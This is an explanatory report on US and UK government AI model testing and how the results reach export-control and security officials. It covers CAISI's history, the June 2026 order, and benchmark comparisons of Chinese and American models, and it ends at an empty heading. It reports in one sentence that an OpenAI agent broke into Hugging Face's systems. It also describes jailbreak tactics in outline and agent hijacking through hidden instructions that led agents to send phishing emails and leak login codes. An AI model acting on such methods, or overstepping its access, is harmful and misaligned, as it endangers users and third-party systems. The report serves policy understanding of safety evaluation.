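# How AI model evaluations inform export controls and national security decisions

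## What do the government testing bodies do, and where do they sit?

The American and British governments each run an office that tests advanced AI models. Both date from around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They measure what a model can do and test the safeguards meant to keep it from helping with crimes or attacks. The American office also compares Chinese models with American ones.

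A government's test of an AI model can lead a company to fix a weakness before release, or an agency to drop a product it meant to buy. It can also lead officials to tighten or loosen the rules on which chips and models may go abroad, and intelligence analysts to revise their view of a rival. In June 2026, a test of a model's protections led the US government to put export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The American testers cannot order any of these actions. They work for a standards agency, and a different agency in the same department has the power to restrict exports.

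### Two kinds of test, two kinds of model

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers might give a model the code of a program with a known flaw, along with the tools a hacker would use, and record whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. They repeat the test on many programs to get a success rate they can compare across models. They often prefer to test a version with its safeguards switched off, because if a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it.

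A high score does not by itself show how dangerous a model is, because someone with a search engine and enough time may already be able to do the same thing. Testers therefore also try to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools that person already has. The method is still unsettled, and NIST, the US standards agency, is taking public comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until February 22, 2027.

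A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold. For example, a tester might ask for help making a toxic chemical. If the model refuses, the tester rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking pieces, or makes up a story about a safety inspection. Any way of prompting that gets past the protections is called a jailbreak. The tester reports how many attempts succeeded and how much work they took.

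Officials need the results of both capability and safeguard evaluations to judge a model. Poor safeguards may matter little if the model has limited capabilities. A very capable model is still a concern even with good safeguards, because a single reliable jailbreak can give users access to every capability the evaluation found.

The value of a safeguard test also depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can add a filter, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download and run the model or train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and no one can recall the copies.

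Several of the Chinese models that the American office has tested are open-weight, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The office finished assessing GLM-5.2 after the release. Findings made after an open-weight model is released cannot stop people from getting it, but they can still affect whether American agencies use it or how officials think about selling chips to China. With a closed American model, testers may get access before release, when the developer can still change the product.

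### From safety institute to CAISI

The American office has had three names. The Biden administration announced the first, the US AI Safety Institute, on November 1, 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was to carry out the Commerce Department's share of an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists its founding tasks as helping develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, working on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could test for emerging risks and "address known impacts". Akin Gump's summary adds work on algorithmic discrimination and on AI that preserves privacy. The institute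 would also align its work with sister institutes in allied countries, the British one first among them.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set out the principles behind this programme in May 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support the institutions working on it. The release also listed practical obstacles, including a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models and immature methods of testing them.

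The second name came with a real change of mission. On June 3, 2025, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had hidden behind national security for too long, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The statement set out six tasks for CAISI:

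- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
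- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later;
- work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help secure US dominance of international standards.

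The third and fourth tasks, comparing Chinese models with American ones and searching the Chinese models for backdoors, were not in the 2023 announcement and became part of the office's written duties only in 2025. The international task also changed, from coordinating with allied institutes to resisting foreign rules that Washington considered excessive. Authenticating AI-generated content is no longer among the six tasks, and the word "safety" no longer appears in them.

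Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since CAISI was to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more positive. He took the focus on vulnerabilities, model evaluation and foreign and domestic risks as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as complementary, and asked lawmakers to give CAISI enough resources and authority. The task list partly supports both views. Testing for dangerous capabilities survived the change, but its stated purpose narrowed to national security and competition, the subjects on which export and defence officials are most likely to want test results.

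### The name CAISSI

The third name came from a change in terminology across the federal government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Outside government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In the order, it means whatever US law already defines as AI. The law firm Wiley Rein advised clients that the order changes federal terminology but not the reach of existing law (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, 2026). Statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old terms unless they are amended. That could still happen, as the order gave Trump's science adviser,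 Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name was in use by October 16, 2026, when *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), listed CAISSI as an author.

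The mission did not change this time. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that they refer to NIST staff generally instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which Lutnick had named as a partner. NIST still uses the older name in the "CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2", which it lists under the new heading, and in December 2026 Giella found some federal agencies still writing "AI".

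### A standards agency and a licensing agency

The office has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and technical standards agency, under all three of its names. NIST has no enforcement powers over AI companies. Its AI standards and risk frameworks are voluntary, as Wiley Rein notes, and companies can legally ignore them unless another authority has written them into a rule or contract.

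CAISI therefore depends on agreements with developers to see models early. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release as well as joint research. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order Trump signed that month seeks about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

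The October 2026 guidance is typical of what NIST can do by itself. It sets out ten practices for companies whose AI agents, meaning models that act on their own through software tools, take significant actions without being instructed to. All ten are voluntary, including the ninth, which is to notify the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the main US rules on exports of commercial technology. It can require a company to get a licence before selling something abroad, and it can refuse the licence.

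CAISI and BIS both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who can therefore pass a CAISI finding to BIS without going through another department. Lutnick's 2025 statement named BIS among the bureaus with which CAISI would regularly "collaborate and coordinate", but it does not require BIS to ask for a test before it writes a rule, or to respond when CAISI reports a worrying result.

The National Security Agency (NSA) sits outside the department, in the American defence establishment. It describes its job as cryptology, which covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA, 2026). Its Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October guidance. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so work that draws on secret intelligence or attack methods needs an agency like the NSA.

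CAISI's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. The two institutes have tested models together since 2024, both before and after CAISI changed its name.

### Export controls, licences and deemed exports

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad, or on giving foreign nationals access to them. In the United States, BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These apply to "commodities, software, and technology", according to BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, so they can apply to a chip, a program or the know-how for making either. They cover purely commercial goods, products with both civilian and military uses, and less sensitive military items.

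Most exports do not need a licence. According to BIS, whether an export needs one depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination, the end user and the end use. The exporter has to work this out before shipping. A processor that can be shipped to a hospital in one country without a licence may need one for a military laboratory in another. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which may grant it, attach conditions or refuse it.

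A licence requirement is formally milder than a ban, but it can have the same effect for a while. The company cannot ship until BIS has decided, so a requirement that takes effect overnight halts sales immediately.

Model tests are more relevant to some of these four factors than to others. If the item is a model, a capability evaluation or safeguard test directly describes its technical characteristics. If the item is a chip, the relevant characteristics are ones such as processing speed, which no test of a Chinese model can measure. Such a test can at most inform a judgement about the destination or end use, for instance how much a Chinese developer would gain from better hardware.

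An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. An American firm that shows controlled code to an Indian engineer in its California office has, for legal purposes, exported the code to India. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a firm needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country.

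According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, the deemed export rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. It also exempts fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and research that uses publicly available information. The rules generally don't cover published software either, which makes open-weight models hard to control once they are released.

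Universities and high-technology laboratories have long applied for deemed-export licences. An AI company would have to do the same if its model or source code came under export controls. Many AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, and they would have to check employees' nationality and immigration status before letting them work on the controlled material.

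## How does a test result reach the officials who decide?

Since 2023 the US government has set up several formal channels for sharing AI test results. Only the first required companies to report, and they reported directly to BIS, the agency that licenses exports. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed this requirement. The later channels depend on companies agreeing to take part or on agencies choosing to share what they know.

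### Mandatory reports to BIS

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from AI companies. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that the department was to use its powers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to report on their work, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with a mandatory survey of companies it had selected, according to Covington & Burling.

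In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter if they passed either of two thresholds. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives these as a model that takes more than 10^26 computational operations to train, or a cluster with connections of at least 300 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Companies would include their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then send follow-up questions. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* (2024) lists cybersecurity measures and red-team results among the subjects of those questions.

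The results in these reports would have come from the companies' own tests, since the rule did not require the government to test anything. They would have gone to BIS, the export control agency, but BIS wanted them for its surveys of the industrial base, as Barker notes, rather than for export control decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as a way to assess defence-relevant capabilities. After a worrying red-team result, BIS would have asked the company more questions, but a licence requirement would not have followed automatically.

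The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was open for public comment until October 11, 2024. Three months later, as Ropes & Gray recount, Trump revoked Biden's order. This removed the main instruction on which BIS had based the rule. In February 2026, a Federal Register tracker still listed the rule as a proposal with no effective date.

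### The 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, which bound federal agencies but not companies. It made the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing and required the institute to report its findings to the president at least once a year.

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a replacement for NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The bigger change for CAISI is that it no longer appears in the text. The new memorandum doesn't mention NIST either, and the Commerce Secretary is not among the officials to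 whom Trump addressed it.

NSPM-11 gives its main testing task to the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. They had 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The methods go to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. This duty covers how agencies should test and does not require anyone to report what a particular test found. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which could contain further duties.

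The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce has lasted longer than the memorandum that prompted it. The AI Safety Institute set it up on November 20, 2024 and chairs it under its new name. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were:

- the Defense Department, including its chief AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
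- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

TRAINS members develop tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-team exercises. Their work covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. An NSA or Energy Department specialist who helps run a test can learn the result without waiting for a formal report. But TRAINS does not bind companies. BIS was also not on the list of founding members, so export officials would have to hear about a result from colleagues elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

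NIST says more than ten agencies were taking part in the TRAINS taskforce by May 2026. A month later, NSPM-11 cancelled the memorandum that NIST had cited as the taskforce's mandate. NSPM-11 does not mention TRAINS, so it neither renews nor abolishes it. The taskforce no longer has a presidential directive behind it, but it can still rely on Lutnick's 2025 instruction that CAISI work with defence and intelligence agencies.

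### The Action Plan and CAISI's public reports

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. The plan confirmed CAISI's existing tasks of testing models for national security risks and searching adversaries' systems for backdoors. It also added the task of studying advanced Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publishing its evaluations "as appropriate" (quoted in Khanna, 2026).

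The plan does not name an official who must receive these evaluations. Publication makes that less important, because BIS, other agencies, Congress and companies can all read a public report. In a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd wrote that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

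Budd wrote because this route seemed to be closing. On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had reined in CAISI. Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal*'s reporting. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. If so, officials could still get its results, but outsiders could no longer check them or ask why nobody had acted on them. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

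The halt was not complete, since CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, quoted it in his August 13 letter to Lutnick. He complained more narrowly that CAISI had reportedly stopped including results on censorship and propaganda in its evaluations of Chinese models, though the Action Plan had directed it to study both. The words "as appropriate" leave the administration room to withhold those results.

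CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. According to Khanna's letter, Collin Burns was out four days after becoming director in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director then ran CAISI on an acting basis. Where no rule requires a result to reach a particular official, much depends on whether CAISI's director can get officials to listen, and each new director has to build relationships with them again.

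The Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, but the page with the details later disappeared from the government's website. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which carries a Reuters report, found no explanation. Outsiders now have less information about what the companies promised, though removing the page does not by itself end the agreements.

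### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created the channel that now matters most for American models. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set it up. Section 3 puts the Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security in charge, with Defense acting through the director of the NSA and Homeland Security through the director of CISA. They must consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary, "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology". Defense One reports that the first draft did not include the quoted words.

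The agencies must first build a classified process for testing and scoring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count toward that score, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's own tests also cover biological and chemical risks. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

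The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The Commerce Secretary and NIST are not on that list, so NIST has a say in designing the process but is not guaranteed one in the determination itself.

Ropes & Gray call it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, lead evaluations of commercial AI. They also warn that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets secret criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory,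 assess models independently, while federal agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, though an extra assessor would add time and cost.

CAISI could still do much of the practical work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected it to play a meaningful part because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. But some officials worried, according to Gizmodo's summary, that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order's text is compatible with both views, since it neither assigns CAISI a task nor takes one away.

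The agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which can happen before the public launch. The developer and the government choose those partners together to improve the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. The text mentions protections for confidentiality and intellectual property but leaves the details to the framework.

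A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) fairly describes the order's purpose as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. A developer may decline, and the order does not specify what the government should do if the early look reveals something alarming.

Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but the clause does not limit their powers under other laws. Defense One reported it as a ban on such requirements, which is broader than the wording. A later clause expressly preserves any authority that the law gives to a department, so BIS kept all its powers over exports.

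The order could hardly have gone further by itself. Just Security pointed out that a president needs a statute, existing or new, to create a licensing system, and the order did not invoke one. Export control law is such a statute, and the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order.

The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, argues that step turned the voluntary scheme into "de facto licensing". Its other main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On June 26 OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

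The GPT-5.6 case shows that a government request can delay a launch even when no rule requires the company to obey. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which the agencies had not finished. The timing makes it plausible that fear of export controls persuaded OpenAI, but this is an inference. The criticism extends beyond the left. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" when Semafor asked him about the framework in August.

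### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the framework by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House met companies on August 4 to go through the final version but did not plan to publish it.

The order classifies the cyber benchmarks, and the threshold is secret too. The order does not classify the framework, but the White House has chosen not to release it. The official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

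What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside the framework, which says that nothing in it restricts them after release.
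- During the 30-day review, the government keeps models in high-security environments, limits employees' access and logs who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, not a single office.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release.

Tests of a near-final version of a model give officials a better idea of what the public will get, but they leave the developer less time to fix a problem before launch.

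A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9, found that companies could not scan or photograph the final document and were largely working from memory. People familiar with the process still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to tell whether a model was covered. The final document also had no procedure for publicly reporting real-world incidents that unreleased advanced models cause. That omission drew attention because an OpenAI agent had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

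Secrecy may also reduce the number of models the government sees. Semafor reported that companies that were not at the briefing might stay away because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. Before the order, the Center for a New American Security (2025) had predicted that voluntary sharing would become less adequate as companies had more to lose from openness. The NSA's deputy director, however, said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

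The White House had still not released the framework on October 13, the date of Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which also tests American models before release. Some members of Congress want a more open arrangement. Nolan (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

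Chinese models are largely outside this channel. Their developers have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill, and many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The administration had considered other tools, including the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply, and an official warning against using Chinese models. Results on American and Chinese models therefore tend to take different routes. The leading closed American models go through a secret process that ends with the NSA director, while CAISI still tests Chinese models, with no official named to receive the results.

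### A duty to report and a duty to act

A duty to report obliges someone to send a result to a particular official, while a duty to act obliges that official to act on it, even if only by making a decision by a certain date and giving reasons. For example, a rule might require BIS to decide within 30 days whether a model needs an export licence if it scores above a set threshold on hacking tests. None of the published American channels includes such a rule.

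The 2023 order came closest to a full duty to report, because it required companies to submit their results. NSM-25 placed a similar duty on the government's own testers. Neither document specified how recipients should respond. The June 2026 order, by contrast, attaches a formal status to a test result. Once the NSA director determines that a model is covered, the 30-day access period becomes available. But the result leads only to an invitation to the developer and does not oblige BIS or any other agency to restrict the model.

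Leaving officials this freedom makes sense because a score can be wrong or out of date, and a fixed rule could force BIS to restrict a model whose developer had already corrected the problem. The drawback is that officials can ignore a serious finding without explaining why. They can also act on a finding that reached them outside formal channels, since their power to restrict exports comes from export control law and does not depend on a report from CAISI or the NSA.

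## How does CAISI measure the gap between Chinese and American models?

On May 1, 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. To estimate a lag like this, CAISI gives Chinese and American models the same tasks and combines each model's results into a single score. It then works out when American developers first reached the Chinese model's score.

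Officials can use an estimate of the gap in months more easily than a table of test results. But the estimate depends on which tasks CAISI picks, how it runs the models and which American models it uses for comparison.

### Choosing the tasks and running the models

CAISI takes its tasks from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The appendices to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contain its most detailed account of the method. The overall comparison in that assessment used 15 benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, science and general knowledge, and mathematics. They include:

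- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which has 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.
- CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI developed from 285 difficult hacking puzzles.
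- PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.
- GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate-level knowledge.

CAISI used the American models through cloud services. It downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, using the settings their developers recommended. To check for mistakes in its setup, it reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks.

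On tasks that required a model to act as an agent, CAISI generally used the same simple agent software for every model and set a fixed budget. On most of these benchmarks, it measured the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

CAISI tested the American models' capabilities without system-level safeguards, which are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests or answers. Both Chinese and American models kept any refusals that developers had trained into them. The results therefore show roughly what the American models can do, but ordinary customers may get much less help with hacking because their versions include the filters.

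### From test results to points

CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so a model's score reflects how hard its tasks were as well as how many it solved. CAISI cannot just average the percentages, because some benchmarks are harder than others and it has not run every model on every benchmark.

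Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ). CAISI finds the values that best fit the successes and failures it recorded. Its version of the method assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty. More elaborate versions also let some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, but CAISI chose the basic version because it is simple and predicts results well. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI weighted all subject areas equally, and all benchmarks equally within each area, so that an area with many benchmarks would not dominate.

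CAISI then converts the abilities into points on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, and one that leads by 200 points has about 3.2 times the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

Suppose an American model solves a task half the time, so its odds of success are 1. A model 200 points lower has odds of about 0.32 and succeeds about 24% of the time. A model 400 points lower has odds of 0.1 and succeeds about 9% of the time. On an easier task that the American model solves 90% of the time, the other two would succeed about 74% and 47% of the time. The same gap in points can therefore correspond to a large or small difference in success rates, depending on the task.

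CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, almost the same as the 200-point gap in the example above. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. V4 Pro would therefore have about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

The contrast is less stark on every individual benchmark. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CTF-Archive-Diamond and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, while both scored 96% on one of the mathematics benchmarks. One reason is that a benchmark can contain many tasks that both models solve and others that neither can, which narrows the difference between their scores.

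A single score also hides differences between skills. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets an overall score somewhere in between. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and picks out each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than any earlier model from that country. It then fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, starting from the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason through problems before answering.

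The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the gap in time. A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier point when American models had the same score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the matching American model is GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also found that the American frontier as a whole tended to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

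If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, these figures imply that the best public American models gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro's score was 28 points either way, which is only about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of tasks and comparison models can matter more than this statistical error.

The conversion from points to months also depends on the speed of American progress. A 460-point gap is about eight months at 60 points a month, but about four at 120. If American progress sped up, Chinese developers could fall further behind in points while their lag in months stayed the same.

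### The DeepSeek models of 2025

CAISI's first big comparison, published on September 30, 2025, reported its main results as differences in scores rather than as a gap in months. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other agencies.

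The largest capability gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the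 American models.

The other main findings, as NIST lists them, were:

- **Jailbreaks:** with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.
- **Censorship and propaganda:** the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.
- **Cost:** one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
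- **Adoption:** downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly described the security and cyber results, but not every capability result. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%, according to scores CAISI republished that December.

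### Kimi K2 Thinking

The December scores come from an assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on November 6, 2025. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind leading American models.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
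| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 50.5% | 36.7% | 65.6% | 42.2% |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% | 49.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% | 42.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8% | 79.3% | 86.9% | 71.2% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 86.2% | 91.8% | 82.3% |

The word "modest" fits some of these results better than others. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored about 14 percentage points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark.

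In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test, compared with 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its question set since the September report, so the two reports' figures are not comparable. Few people were using the model, which had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month.

CAISI's assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship scores, which fits Khanna's complaint that it had stopped reporting them.

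### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

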